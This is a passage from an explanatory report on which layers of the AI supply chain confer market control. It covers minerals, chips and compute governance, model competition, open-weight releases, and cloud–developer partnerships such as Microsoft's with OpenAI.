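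On the other hand, 3.1 billion dollars is only about a hundredth of one per cent of American GDP, which is hard to reconcile with power over a whole economy. But CSIS's *De-risking Gallium Supply Chains* cites a 2022 analysis by USGS experts in which losing 30 per cent of gallium supply cuts American output by 602 billion dollars. That is almost 200 times the later figure, for a smaller disruption. Much of the gap is probably due to how much of the electronics industry is assumed to stop in each analysis. The evidence therefore supports the mechanism much better than it supports any particular figure for the damage.

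The loss also depends on how much more other producers can supply. USGS's *Methodology and Technical Input for the 2025 U.S. List of Critical Minerals* (2025) models over 1,200 disruptions, covering 84 mineral commodities. In each one, a single country stops supplying the United States for a year. The report estimates how much other producers could add from spare capacity, calculates the new price, and traces the effects through 402 industries. It counts industries' lost output separately from the higher prices they pay.

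Russia and South Africa both produce large amounts of palladium. If Russia stopped supplying it, the model predicts that its price would rise by 24 per cent but available supply would fall by only about 5 per cent, partly because South Africa has spare capacity. The researchers did not model both countries stopping at once, which they expect would be much worse. A producer with a large share is therefore a chokepoint only if other producers can't expand quickly, which Akimitsu's index doesn't measure.

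### Ore in the ground and refineries above it

Akimitsu calculates the HHI by country at three stages to separate control of ore from control of refining. Other countries can build their own refineries if one country has them all, but they can only stockpile or find a substitute if it has all the ore. Reserves are the part of a mineral that companies can extract profitably at current prices with current technology.

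| Mineral | Reserves | Mining | Refining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copper | 745 | 1,206 | 2,584 |
| Graphite | 1,833 | 6,114 | 8,649 |
| Cobalt | 2,815 | 5,562 | 6,241 |
| Tungsten | 3,064 | 6,242 | No figure |
| Rare earths | 3,394 | 5,054 | 8,100 |

Concentration rises from left to right in every row. China has 1.3 per cent of the world's cobalt reserves but refines 79 per cent of the world's cobalt. It has 32 per cent of graphite reserves and processes 93 per cent of graphite. Brazil has about a quarter of the world's reserves of both graphite and rare earths but produces almost none of either. Akimitsu infers that countries and companies created this concentration, and that industrial policy can change it.

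This inference seems right for refining but is less convincing for ore. Four of the five minerals already score above 1,800 in the ground. Akimitsu calls cobalt the only one whose ore is concentrated, because the Democratic Republic of the Congo has half the reserves. But China has slightly more than half the reserves of both tungsten and rare earths, and both score higher than cobalt. Reserves also aren't a purely geological measure, since a higher price can make a deposit worth mining and so turn it into a reserve.

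Gallium fits the argument best. It has no ore of its own, and producers recover it as a by-product of processing bauxite into alumina, the raw material for aluminium. Western refineries process about a third of the world's alumina but recover almost none of the gallium in it. Akimitsu cites an assessment that existing bauxite and zinc processing could supply five times current gallium production. This would require extra equipment at existing plants but no new mines.

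But concentration that people created can still be slow to undo, and the dominant supplier has real power until others can match its position. Germany, Hungary and Kazakhstan each gave up gallium production when cheaper Chinese material appeared, and an investor who builds a new plant today must expect the same price competition. Chinese refiners also have decades of experience that lowers their costs. A new mine typically takes a decade or more from discovery to first production. Switching to a manufactured material may not help, because China has an even larger share of battery-grade synthetic graphite (91 to 94 per cent) than of mined graphite.

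### Why compute is easier to govern than data or algorithms

An earlier version of the upstream argument concerns compute as a whole. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, asked which input to AI a government could best use to influence its development. They chose compute because of four properties:

- It is detectable. Training a leading model takes thousands of chips in a data centre that uses a great deal of power. They cite an estimate that only about 140 data centres worldwide were in the class above 100 megawatts in 2023.
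- It is excludable, meaning that its owner can keep others from using it. A chip is a physical object, and while one customer uses its capacity, another can't. Data and algorithms are easy to copy once someone publishes them. In the 1970s the American government tried and failed to restrict the RSA encryption algorithm.
- It is quantifiable. An inspector can count chips and look up how many operations each performs per second. Nobody has an equally good measure of research talent.
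- Its supply chain is concentrated, with ASML, TSMC and Nvidia each dominating one step. This strengthens the other three properties, because a government has only a few companies to watch.

The researchers rate compute high on all four. Data and algorithms are hard to detect, and the supply of data is widely dispersed. A government that controls compute could see who is training large models, direct capacity towards projects it favours, and cut off developers who break the rules.

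They also describe limits to this approach. Running a single copy of a finished model takes far less compute than training it, so the approach suits AI development better than AI use. Some specialised models could be dangerous despite needing little compute. Monitoring could also threaten privacy and concentrate power in whoever does it. The co-authors disagree about which measures would be desirable.

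### How far the four properties still hold

Large training sites have become easier to detect. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) covers 500 systems and finds that the power needs of the leading ones doubled every year. The largest in March 2025, xAI's Colossus, had 200,000 chips and used 300 megawatts, as much as 250,000 households. The United States had about 75 per cent of the total computing performance in the dataset and China 15 per cent.

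Small sites are the greater difficulty. Barnett (2026), of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, wants governments to keep the option of halting AI development. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett agrees that a relatively small number of large data centres still contain most of the world's AI computing power, but worries about the chips elsewhere. Smuggling and legal sales are both spreading these chips. Researchers are also getting better at distributed training, which splits one training run across several sites that might each be too small to attract attention.

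A government that controls chips can keep a rival from training new models much more easily than it can stop the rival from using existing ones. According to Barnett, training a leading model may require 10,000 to 100,000 GPUs, but a cluster of only a few can run it. The parameters of the largest open-weight models take up about one terabyte, which fits on an ordinary hard drive.

Chips are as easy to count as they were in 2024, but the count is now a weaker guide to what a developer can build. Barnett cites estimates that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. After three years, a developer would need 1/27 of the original compute at the slow end and 1/216,000 at the fast end. A legal threshold based on training compute would miss a growing number of capable models unless lawmakers kept lowering it.

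Developers can also make a model more capable without further training by giving it more compute when it answers. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) warns that this might let a model below a legal threshold match one above it. *Beyond Training* (2026) treats this as a separate problem from better algorithms, since the developer uses no extra training compute that a regulator could notice. The effect has limits, because a model may not be able to use 100,000 times more compute well. Barnett adds that if dangerous uses need a lot of compute, they may be possible only in large data centres, which are the easiest to monitor.

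Verification is weaker than Sastry and colleagues suggest. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, finds that the European Union, the United States and Britain have all relied on developers' self-reported figures. Chips with built-in meters could check those figures, but Ansari cites an estimate that they would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to come into widespread use. Ansari warns that chipmaking may not stay concentrated for much longer than that.

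Recent evidence suggests that control will last longer in lithography. In October 2026 the Chinese start-up Langdao Silex presented a prototype EUV light source, one component of a complete machine, and promised to commercialise it in three to five years. Jo (2026), in *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide*, reports that the prototype performs far below commercial requirements and that experts doubt China can build a viable EUV machine within a decade. Li (2026), in *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W*, also names output power and long-term stability as major obstacles.

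China has made more progress with the previous generation of machines, which use deep ultraviolet (DUV) light. It has begun producing its own and is moving towards limited commercial use, according to *China's first home-grown immersion DUV production reveals real test beyond prototypes* (Li, 2026). This could matter for AI, because Sastry and colleagues note an argument that chipmakers could produce advanced chips without EUV, though much less efficiently. ASML's score of 10,000 is for the market in EUV machines, but the market for ways of making advanced chips may be somewhat wider.

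Concentrated supply is thus the property that has held up best since 2024, but supporters of the upstream view disagree about whether to preserve it. Akimitsu considers it a vulnerability and wants governments to support new suppliers, at least of minerals. Barnett recommends preserving it through export controls on chipmaking equipment, because every additional factory makes new chips harder to track.

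## The downstream view: control lies with models, applications and customers

Supporters of the downstream view think the firms that deal directly with users, such as chatbot providers, have a stronger position than ASML, which sells its machines to a few chipmakers. They argue that chips are valuable because people want what models and applications can do, and that a supplier people rely on every day is hard to replace too.

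The downstream view combines two claims that partly conflict. The first is that only a few firms will be able to supply the best foundation models, so every application developer will depend on them. The second is that models will become so similar that lasting advantage will come from distribution, customer data, trust and a place in people's daily work. If a law firm could switch models without noticing a difference, a model's developer would have little power over it.

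### Why training costs favour a few suppliers

Korinek and Vipra make the fullest economic case for concentration among models in *Concentrating Intelligence* (2024), published in *Economic Policy* in 2025. Their argument starts with the cost of pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from broad data. This cost is the same however many people later use the model. They cite an estimate of 130 million dollars for the compute that trained Google's Gemini Ultra in 2023. Fine-tuning, which adapts a model to a particular use, adds a much smaller fixed cost each time. Each answer from the finished model costs little to produce. In November 2024 OpenAI charged 1 dollar for 100,000 tokens of output from GPT-4o, which was probably close to its own cost.

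If F is the fixed cost per year, n the number of users and c the yearly cost of serving one user, then

average cost per user = F/n + c

With invented figures, and c at 50 dollars, the advantage of size looks like this:

| Fixed cost | Users in the market | Average cost with one firm | Average cost with five equal firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion dollars | 20 million | 100 dollars | 300 dollars |
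| 1 billion dollars | 500 million | 52 dollars | 60 dollars |
| 10 billion dollars | 500 million | 70 dollars | 150 dollars |

In the small market, one large firm could undercut all five rivals and still make a profit. In the large market, its advantage is only 8 dollars, which a slightly better product might outweigh. But if training becomes ten times more expensive, the advantage grows to 80 dollars. Fixed costs therefore lead to concentration only if they are large relative to the market.

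Korinek and Vipra report that spending on compute for leading systems grew by a factor of about 3.1 per year over 15 years. At that rate, 130 million dollars in 2023 becomes almost 4 billion in 2026. They also expect the market to grow, but say it is unclear whether the market or compute spending will grow faster.

Economies of scope add to the advantage. Suppose a general model costs 1 billion dollars to train and 20 million to adapt to each industry. Serving ten industries would cost 1.2 billion dollars, whereas ten separate models at 1 billion each would cost 10 billion. To compete, a developer that serves one industry would need a much cheaper way to train its model.

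The cost argument is weaker if popular developers spend heavily on running their models. *Old Moats for New Models*, by Azoulay, Krieger and Nagaraj, cites an informal estimate that each week of running ChatGPT may have cost more than training GPT-4. If that is even roughly right, c matters far more than F/n for a popular service, and being the largest supplier saves less than the argument suggests.

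### Talent, data and the risk of tipping

Talent and data could favour the leaders even if training were cheap. Researchers prefer employers with plenty of compute and strong colleagues, so newcomers often have to pay more to hire them. Data has also become harder to collect. Korinek and Vipra cite a finding that 79 per cent of American news sites blocked OpenAI's data-collecting software. Developers can partly replace such material with synthetic data generated by models, but this uses more compute.

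Korinek and Vipra's larger worry is tipping, in which a market with many competitors ends up with one or two. They compare models with the digital platforms of the early 2000s, many of which lost money for years before a few survivors began to earn monopoly profits. Four forces helped those platforms tip, and they apply to models to different degrees:

- Economies of scale and scope are about as large for models as they were for platforms.
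- Network effects are much weaker. A social network is more useful when your friends join, but you gain little when another person starts using ChatGPT.
- User data helps in both cases, but it isn't the main source of better models. A lagging firm may even benefit more from extra data than the leader if the returns to data fall quickly enough.
- Inertia is strong in both cases.

They add that AI developers, unlike platforms, can use better internal models to build the next model faster and so pull further ahead. When they wrote, AI produced more than 25 per cent of new code at Google, a share that leading developers have since far exceeded. This loop could turn a small lead into a monopoly, but only if rivals have noticeably worse tools. If several leading developers speed up together, the gaps between them may hardly change.

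So far the market has not tipped. The first version of *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* (2023) described GPT-4 as having a clear technical lead. Just over a year later, 16 developers had models that beat the original GPT-4 on LMSYS, a leaderboard where users compare two models' answers and choose the better one. xAI reached the top three within 17 months of its founding. The best model, from OpenAI, beat Google's best in only about 55 per cent of comparisons.

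Korinek and Vipra think pricing was close to Bertrand competition, in which firms with near-identical products undercut one another until the price only covers the cost of serving one more customer. In the example above, every firm would charge 50 dollars and lose its entire fixed cost. Investors may stop funding such losses, so low prices and many sellers don't rule out later concentration. The tipping argument is therefore hard to refute, since its supporters can read fierce competition as the stage before a shake-out. The growth to 47 developers by April 2026, on the OECD count, is evidence against an early shake-out but can't exclude a later one.

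### The British reviews

Britain's Competition and Markets Authority turned these concerns into policy early on. Korinek and Vipra report that the Authority's September 2023 review proposed principles for keeping the market open. The principles included access to data and computing power, a mix of open and closed models, interoperability (different firms' products working together), fair dealing and transparency.

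An update in 2024 named three risks. Firms that control critical inputs might restrict access to them. Companies that already dominate consumer or business markets might distort competition among models. Partnerships between major firms might extend their existing power. Only the second is strictly a downstream concern, and a firm could distort competition this way without having the best model. For example, a company that supplies most offices with their email and word processor could favour its own assistant even if a rival's were better.

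In July 2024 the British, European and American authorities raised similar concerns in their *Joint statement on competition in generative AI foundation models and AI products*. The statement gave them no new powers, and each authority kept the right to make its own decisions. These documents warn of risks but do not establish that any firm has broken the law.

### What surrounds a model

Many inventors fail to profit from their inventions. Azoulay and his colleagues explain this with economist David Teece's 1986 theory. An innovator's profit depends on appropriability, meaning how well it can stop others from copying its knowledge, and on complementary assets, the other things it needs to turn that knowledge into a product people will buy. For example, the patents on synthetic insulin formulations expired more than two decades ago, yet Eli Lilly and Novo Nordisk still dominate the market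 through their brands and distribution.

Patents protect models poorly. Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017. Developers can keep their parameters secret, and much of the skill of training is hard to write down, but staff change employers and secrets leak. Azoulay and colleagues therefore expect lasting advantage to come from six complementary assets:

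- Compute for training. Meta planned to have 350,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips by the end of 2024, worth about 10 billion dollars at retail prices.
- The capacity to serve a model reliably to many users, including through browsers and messaging apps that the firm already owns.
- Safety and governance, such as audits and complaint handling, which can earn the trust of customers and regulators.
- Benchmarks, the tests that developers use to compare models.
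- Training data that isn't public.
- Data network effects, in which users' corrections improve the model.

This list supports the claim that advantage lies outside the model, but it gives independent application developers little reason for optimism, because most of the six assets help a firm make or run models, and large technology companies hold many of them. Azoulay and colleagues predict a concentrated model layer, with start-ups confined to applications and depending on model suppliers much as smartphone developers depend on app stores. They also warn that powerful model suppliers could weaken the incentive to invent new applications.

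Customer data is one asset that the largest companies already have. World Commerce Review's *Big techs' AI empire* draws on Hagiu and Wright (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Competition Policy*, to list the sources of this data: Meta has Instagram, Facebook and WhatsApp; Google has Gmail, Maps and Search; and Microsoft has LinkedIn and Microsoft 365. Such companies have been quietly changing their terms of use so that they can train models on this data.

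Data can also help without being used for training. Korinek and Vipra cite economist Joshua Gans's distinction between training data, which mainly affects who can enter a market, and input data, which affects the quality of existing products. An assistant that arranges meetings, for example, needs to read the user's calendar and email. A company that already runs both services can offer such an assistant immediately, even with an ordinary model, while a start-up has to ask for access.

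A lot of valuable data belongs to the customer, such as a manufacturer's years of records on its machines and product quality, or a hospital's treatment histories. If several models could use the hospital's records equally well, the hospital could invite competing offers and might keep most of the benefit. Customer data gives an AI supplier lasting power only if the supplier controls the data or the data is difficult to move.

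Analysis Group's *Competition and the AI Stack* (2026), an interview with the economist Catherine Tucker, supports this focus on the customer's end of the stack. Tucker expects many competition experts to concentrate on applications, where she looks for network effects, switching costs and data. A shared workspace in which colleagues and their AI agents edit the same files could have network effects that a private chatbot lacks.

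### Why firms give models away

Open-weight models are a problem for both claims. If anyone can download a good model, a few developers can't easily control the supply, and start-ups can build products without asking permission. A firm that has spent billions of dollars training a model therefore needs a reason to release its weights.

Foster calls the reasons "strategic market openness". OpenAI's business is selling the best model, whereas Meta earns its money from advertising and uses models to support its other businesses, so giving Llama away loses Meta few sales. Meta was also late to language models, and Korinek and Vipra argue that its first Llama was too far behind for Meta to compete in any other way. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, has also argued that "open-source software often becomes an industry standard", which would make it easier for Meta to add other people's improvements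 to its own products.

Other firms use openness to sell something else. Google released TensorFlow, a software library for building AI that works especially well with the chips in Google's cloud. Google, OpenAI and xAI have also released smaller or older models while keeping their best ones closed, much as an app offers a free version to attract paying customers. Foster suggests that openness may help Chinese developers such as DeepSeek and Alibaba compete despite trade restrictions. Some projects, such as BLOOM, a multilingual model from a large research collaboration, have public aims.

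Foster then sorts the relations between AI suppliers and downstream firms into five types, to replace the older scheme that assumed a transaction.

| Relation | What the downstream firm gets | What the supplier keeps | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical | A finished service under contract | Most of the AI skills and decisions | John Deere's farming systems |
| Captive platform | Paid access to models through a software interface | The models, data and compute | OpenAI's main GPT models |
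| Open platform | A choice of models, including those of competitors | The infrastructure they run on | Amazon Bedrock |
| Controlled openness | Parameters to download and adapt | Training data and licence conditions | Llama, Qwen |
| Openness | Models and tools under permissive licences | Very little | BLOOM |

The downstream firm generally gains freedom further down the table but needs more skill. An insurer with two programmers may do better on a captive platform than with a free model it can't run properly.

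Many open-weight releases also have limits. The licence for Alibaba's Qwen1.5 allowed free use only below 100 million users. Google's licence for Gemma also covers any model trained on Gemma's output. Few developers publish their full training data, so a downstream firm can keep and adapt the version it has downloaded, but it usually can't recreate the model and still depends on the developer for the next version.

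A competitive model layer now looks less dependent on a single firm than Azoulay and colleagues feared. They thought it might depend on one "rogue" giant, most likely Meta, choosing openness to weaken its rivals. Foster lists open releases up to August 2025 from firms in the United States, China, France and the United Arab Emirates, with quite different motives. If one of these firms closed its next model, others would probably continue to release open ones.

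### What happened when models became free

An early test came in 2023, when Meta offered Llama only to approved applicants and someone posted its parameters online within about a week. Universities and start-ups quickly built their own versions. By the end of that year, according to Azoulay and colleagues, 30 per cent of the language models that start-ups and academic groups introduced came from Llama or its direct descendants. A leaked Google memo warned that neither Google nor OpenAI had a "moat", a lasting defence against competitors.

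The leak of the first Llama model doesn't show whether advantage lies in what surrounds a model. Customers kept adopting the closed models of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google after the leak, which seems to support that claim. But Llama was clearly weaker than the best closed models, so customers may simply have been paying for better answers.

Later comparisons are more useful because the gap in quality has narrowed. In November 2024 Meta's best open model was 73 points behind OpenAI's best on the LMSYS leaderboard, so users would prefer the OpenAI model in about 60 per cent of comparisons. In late 2026 the best open-weight models, most of them Chinese, were some months behind the best closed ones. That lag matters for the hardest tasks, but an application that sorts customer emails may not need the newest model.

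The difference in money is much larger. Tech Policy Press' *Is Open Source AI Really the Dangerous Path* gives figures from a report by Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser. Open models do about a third of the world's AI work but collect about 4 per cent of the money. Closed models therefore collect roughly twelve times as much per unit of work:

(96 / 67) ÷ (4 / 33) ≈ 12

This ratio overstates the difference in what customers pay for the same task. A company that runs an open model on its own machines pays for chips and electricity instead, and closed models probably do more of the difficult work. Mozilla also campaigns for open AI. Even so, a lead of a few months alone does not easily explain a twelvefold difference, which suggests that customers also pay for reliability, support and a finished product.

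### Do customers actually switch?

Many analysts object that downstream firms have little power because customers can leave, and that the market is still open. *Contested Ground* (2025), a study of early competition in generative AI, reports that business customers use several providers at once. A summary by the Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard adds that generative AI mostly helps people individually, without connecting them to other users, and that its data loops appear weaker than those of earlier platforms.

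Among chatbots, however, usage has become more concentrated. Fideres' *The AI Boom Is Following a Familiar Script* puts the combined share of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini at around 85 per cent in 2025 and roughly 91 per cent in 2026. Even if the three split that 91 per cent equally, the HHI would be about 2,760, well above the American threshold of 1,800. The combined share doesn't measure loyalty, because it stays the same when someone moves from ChatGPT to Claude. It suggests that smaller suppliers struggle to win users, but the three leaders may still compete fiercely with each other.

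Developers who buy through OpenRouter, where switching is easy, behave very differently from chatbot users, and Chinese open-weight models had about two-thirds of the activity in Akimitsu's data. This contrast is probably the best evidence for the second claim, because cheap open models do well when models compete with little around them, while three brands dominate when the model comes inside a familiar product.

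Business customers fall somewhere between these cases. Fideres, an economic consultancy, warns that switching costs will build up as companies develop workflows, skills and agents around one model. *The Inference Bottleneck* (2026) assumes a similar dependence, without measuring it, in a mathematical model of competition between a model supplier and its own customers. A company may depend on one supplier even when the market has many, because it has designed a product around a particular model's features or fine-tuned that model on its own data. The paper also notes that companies increasingly put routing software between their products and the models, which may make switching cheaper.

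A customer that uses several suppliers may still find it hard to leave any of them. A bank might use one company's model for programming and another's for customer service, and struggle to replace either. Surveys that count suppliers would classify this bank as flexible.

Rapid progress can even discourage switching. Suppose a rival's model would save a company $2,000 a month, but rewriting and retesting the company's software to use it would cost $15,000. The switch would take seven and a half months to pay for itself. If leads last only a few months, the current supplier will probably have caught up by then, so it makes sense to stay. The leading model can therefore change often while most customers keep the same supplier.

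Korinek and Vipra suggest ways to reduce these costs. Common standards for software interfaces would make it easier for businesses to change models, and services that offer several models for one flat fee would encourage individuals to try more than one. They also suggest that regulators could require developers to share some data, though this may conflict with privacy laws such as the EU's General Data Protection Regulation. Common interfaces would help most with simple applications. A company whose agents rely on one supplier's memory and tools would still have to rebuild and test those agents before switching suppliers.

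## The integration view: control lies with firms present in several layers

Supporters of the integration view think control comes from combining layers rather than from any single dominant layer. A cloud company that also trains models and sells office software has options that a specialist lacks, even if the specialist has a larger share of its own market. The cloud company can give its own models first use of scarce chips, or add them to a software subscription that customers already pay for.

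Studying one market at a time can miss the control a firm gains from being present in several layers. Suppose one company has 30 per cent of each of three markets: cloud services, models and office software. If three unrelated companies held those shares instead and nothing else differed, each market's HHI would be the same, but only the single company could use its position in one market to win customers in another.

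### The cloud-model-data loop

The "cloud-model-data loop" that Gambacorta and Shreeti describe works roughly like this:

1. A cloud company owns the compute that training requires. It can train its own models or supply a start-up in return for a stake and a promise to use its cloud.
2. The company adds the model to products that people already use. Microsoft has put its Copilot assistant into its office applications, and Google shows answers from its Gemini model in search results, as World Commerce Review notes.
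3. People who use these products generate questions, corrections and documents, which the company can train on if its terms allow.
4. The extra data improves the next model, which attracts more users.

The last step leads back to the model rather than the cloud, but the two are commercially linked. Amazon, Microsoft and Google rent out models through their clouds, and a customer who comes for a model also pays for computing. That income helps pay for more data centres.

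Data is probably the weakest part of the loop, since Korinek and Vipra do not consider user data the main source of better models. *Global giants in the AI supply chain* (Frost, Rishabh and Shreeti, 2026) points out that OpenAI and Anthropic are at the frontier with little presence in the markets for compute and cloud. If the loop were decisive, the companies with the most compute and user data should also have the best models.

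Both start-ups needed other companies' machines and money. Gambacorta and Shreeti report that large technology companies provided 67 per cent of the funding for generative AI start-ups in 2023. The link between the cloud and model layers is therefore well supported, whether or not one firm owns both.

### Counting the layers each firm occupies

The study Frost and his co-authors wrote for the BIS is the best available measurement of how far the largest firms have spread across layers. They used public product information to decide which of five layers each of the world's top 20 AI firms was in. Nine were in most or all of them: Nvidia, Apple, Alphabet (Google's parent company), Microsoft, Amazon and Meta in the United States, and Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance in China. The seven most valuable of the 20 firms, all American, were together worth more than twice as much as the other 13.

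To follow the change over time, the researchers used 10-Ks, the annual reports that listed American companies file with the securities regulator. A language model analysed the section of each 10-K that describes the company's products and markets, and identified the layers in which each of ten very large American companies operated that year. The average firm was in two layers in the early 2000s. By 2020–24 it was in three to four, and some firms were in all five. These figures leave out any layer in which a firm builds only for its own use, so they understate how much the firms can do for themselves.

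The researchers also looked at deals, mostly investments in other companies. They trained a second model to assign each target company to a layer, based on its description in the commercial database PitchBook.

| Layer of the target company | The ten giants' share of deals in the latest period |
|---|---|
| Models | Nearly 70% |
| Applications | 33% |
| Infrastructure | 32% |
| Data tools | About 30% |
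| Compute | 15% |

The figure for models is a share of the deals that AI producers made, so it presumably leaves out most investments by venture capital funds. It also appears to measure the number of deals rather than their dollar value, in which case a small stake counts as much as a huge one.

The trend in layers also has limits. The sample includes only firms that are giants today, so it leaves out any company that stayed in one layer and declined. Tesla and Meta went public only in 2010 and 2012, so the early averages cover fewer firms. A layer counts the same whether the firm leads it or sells very little there. The broadest firms tend to be the most valuable, but it isn't clear whether integration made them rich or they expanded because they could afford to.

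### Why integration can lower prices

Economists have long had reason to welcome some vertical mergers, because they can eliminate double marginalisation. This occurs when two firms in a chain both have market power and each adds its own margin, making the final price higher than a single firm would choose.

Suppose one company has the only cloud that can run a certain service, and another has the only application. The monthly price P and the number of subscriptions Q are related by

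P = 100 − Q

Each subscription costs the cloud company 20 dollars to serve. The application developer has no costs except what it pays for the cloud, which is w dollars per subscription. Its profit is

(100 − Q − w) × Q

which is highest when Q = (100 − w)/2. The cloud company can work this out too, so it picks the w that maximises its own profit:

(w − 20) × (100 − w)/2

The best choice is halfway between 20 and 100, so w is 60. The developer then sells 20 subscriptions at 80 dollars each.

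If the two companies merge, the combined firm counts the cloud at its real cost of 20 dollars. Its profit is (80 − Q) × Q, which is highest at 40 subscriptions and a price of 60 dollars.

| | Two separate monopolists | One integrated firm |
|---|---|---|
| Price | 80 dollars | 60 dollars |
| Subscriptions | 20 | 40 |
| Cloud company's profit | 800 dollars | (combined) |
| Developer's profit | 400 dollars | (combined) |
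| Total profit | 1,200 dollars | 1,600 dollars |
| Users' benefit beyond what they pay | 200 dollars | 800 dollars |

Everyone gains from the merger, and users gain more than the firms. The separate developer sets too high a price because it ignores the 40 dollars the cloud company earns on every extra subscription.

This result depends on both layers being monopolies. If many developers sold the same application, competition would push their price down to the 60 dollars they pay for the cloud, and there would be no second margin for a merger to remove. Models and most applications have several sellers, so the saving in AI is probably smaller than in the example. A contract can also remove the second margin without a merger. If the cloud company charged 20 dollars per subscription plus a fixed monthly fee, the developer would choose a price of 60 dollars.

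### Why the same merger can shut out rivals

If other developers also need the merged firm's cloud, the firm could engage in foreclosure, which means using control of an essential input to shut out or weaken downstream rivals. The simplest method is to refuse to supply them, but the firm could also charge them more, give them slower service or make them wait for new chips.

Foreclosing a rival costs a firm some of the sales it makes to that rival. Suppose a cloud company earns 10 dollars a month for each customer of a rival's chatbot that runs on its cloud. Its own chatbot earns 30 dollars per customer, plus the same 10 dollars for the cloud. The cloud company loses 10 dollars for every customer who leaves the rival, but earns 40 for each one who moves to its own chatbot. Foreclosure therefore pays if more than a quarter of the departing customers make that move. A cloud company with no chatbot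 has no such reason to drive the rival's customers away.

Owning part of a chatbot developer gives a cloud company a weaker incentive to foreclose than owning all of it. Microsoft (2025) put its stake in OpenAI at roughly 27 per cent. With that share of the chatbot's profit, the cloud company in the example would receive 10 + 0.27 × 30 = 18.10 dollars for each customer who moved. More than 55 per cent of the customers would therefore have to move for foreclosure to be profitable. Real partnerships are harder to assess because they can also include revenue shares and exclusive rights.

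### Integration by contract

Cloud companies and leading model developers have mostly formed partnerships instead of merging. In January 2024 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) ordered five companies to provide information about three of these partnerships: Microsoft with OpenAI, and Amazon and Google each with Anthropic. The FTC's staff report on the results, *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), has many company names and figures blacked out. It cites press reports and company statements that Microsoft had invested 13.75 billion dollars, Amazon 8 billion and Google 2.55 billion.

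Not every term applied to every partnership, but together they gave the cloud companies a good deal of what they would have got from a merger:

- They received equity and a share of revenue, and the developers agreed to spend much of the investment on their partner's cloud. One cloud company's list of reasons for its partnership began with the chance to secure a large cloud commitment.
- At least one developer could not release a new model through its own interface before the model was on its partner's cloud.
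- Several partnerships gave the cloud company access to models and training methods. One company described its partnership as a "bridge" until its own model was competitive, and one planned to train its own models on its partner's output.
- At least one cloud company saw its partner's weekly revenue trends. One called its partnership a "crystal ball" for future infrastructure needs.

The access to technology and information may matter more than the money. A rival cloud company can match an investment, but it can't easily buy another developer's training methods or customer figures. All three cloud companies also develop models that may compete with their partners'.

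The partnerships are also hard to leave. OpenAI agreed in July 2019 to move its services to Azure, Microsoft's cloud, and changes to its public code suggest the move was still under way 17 months later. Amazon offers its Trainium chips only through its own cloud, so a developer that builds on them would have to rewrite software to leave.

The FTC staff said a cloud company might foreclose its partner's rivals by limiting the compute available to them, but did not find that any company had done so. In 2023 one of the cloud companies wrote internally that it could not serve a growing number of start-ups that needed short bursts of GPU capacity. But chips were scarce everywhere at the time, so this would probably have happened to some extent without any partnership. Exclusive contracts could also harm other cloud companies, which lose the chance to supply a very large customer.

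Two commissioners objected to this part of the report. Ferguson (2025), in *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, joined by Melissa Holyoak, supported publishing the contract terms but called the section on possible effects speculation. Ferguson advised readers to skip it or read it "with tremendous skepticism", because the study had covered only three partnerships in less than a year. The staff had also written that analysing the effects on competition was beyond their scope. Britain's Competition and Markets Authority had opened and closed inquiries into both Anthropic partnerships by the time the FTC report came out. The objection is fair about effects, but it does not weaken the evidence about contract terms, because much of that evidence came from the companies' own documents.

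### Microsoft and OpenAI loosen their ties

The partnership between Microsoft and OpenAI has changed a great deal since the FTC collected its evidence. In 2023 Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said that if OpenAI disappeared, Microsoft had the rights, people, compute and data to continue the work alone. The two companies signed a new agreement in October 2025 and amended it in April 2026 (OpenAI, 2026). Several terms in the October agreement depended on artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can match people at most mental work.

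| Term | Before October 2025 | October 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's choice of cloud | Microsoft was the exclusive supplier from 2019 and later had a right of first refusal | No right of first refusal, but the models' software interface stayed exclusive to Azure | Any cloud for every product, though new products normally launch first on Azure |
| Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's technology | Exclusive | Exclusive until AGI, with rights to models and products until 2032 | Non-exclusive until 2032 |
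| OpenAI's revenue share payments to Microsoft | Yes | Until an expert panel verifies AGI | Until 2030, with a cap on the total |

Microsoft was reluctant to give up exclusivity. When OpenAI announced new investors and partners between the two agreements, Microsoft responded in a joint statement with OpenAI that its exclusive licence had not changed. The April amendment ended that exclusivity. By then, OpenAI already had deals with Amazon's and Google's clouds, as Foley (2026) observes in *Microsoft, OpenAI Amend Their Agreement Again*. By the end of July, Amazon had completed a $50 billion investment for about 5 per cent of OpenAI, according to a Financial Times report cited in Insider Monkey's *Amazon (AMZN) Paid $50 Billion for OpenAI*.

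Microsoft's revenue from OpenAI grew while its control weakened. It recorded 24.1 billion dollars of revenue from OpenAI in the year to June 2026, according to *Microsoft (NASDAQ: MSFT) Books $24.1 Billion From OpenAI* (Prior, 2026). In the next quarter it recorded 10 billion dollars, about 11 per cent of its total revenue, according to *Bigger than Bing or Xbox* (Bishop, 2026). That is about two-thirds more than the previous year's quarterly average. Microsoft doesn't publish its margin on this business, so its profit from OpenAI is unknown.

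Microsoft also depends on OpenAI, a customer that provides around 70 per cent of its AI revenue, according to an analysis of its filings in Corden (2026), *"Around 70%" of Microsoft's AI business still depends ENTIRELY on OpenAI*. Microsoft has since reduced its dependence on OpenAI's technology. It is building its own frontier models (Sweezy, 2026, *Microsoft Reduces OpenAI Dependency With In-House Frontier Models*) and has added Anthropic's Claude models to parts of Copilot (Malik, 2026, *Microsoft Gives Up Exclusive Rights to OpenAI Models Amid Partnership Reset*).

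For several years, Microsoft had exclusive rights to some of the world's best models without owning their developer. A table of market shares would not have shown those rights, which supports the integration view. But Microsoft's contractual control lasted only until OpenAI could attract other large suppliers and renegotiate. Microsoft's decision to build its own models suggests that it, too, considers a contract an imperfect substitute for operating in the model layer.

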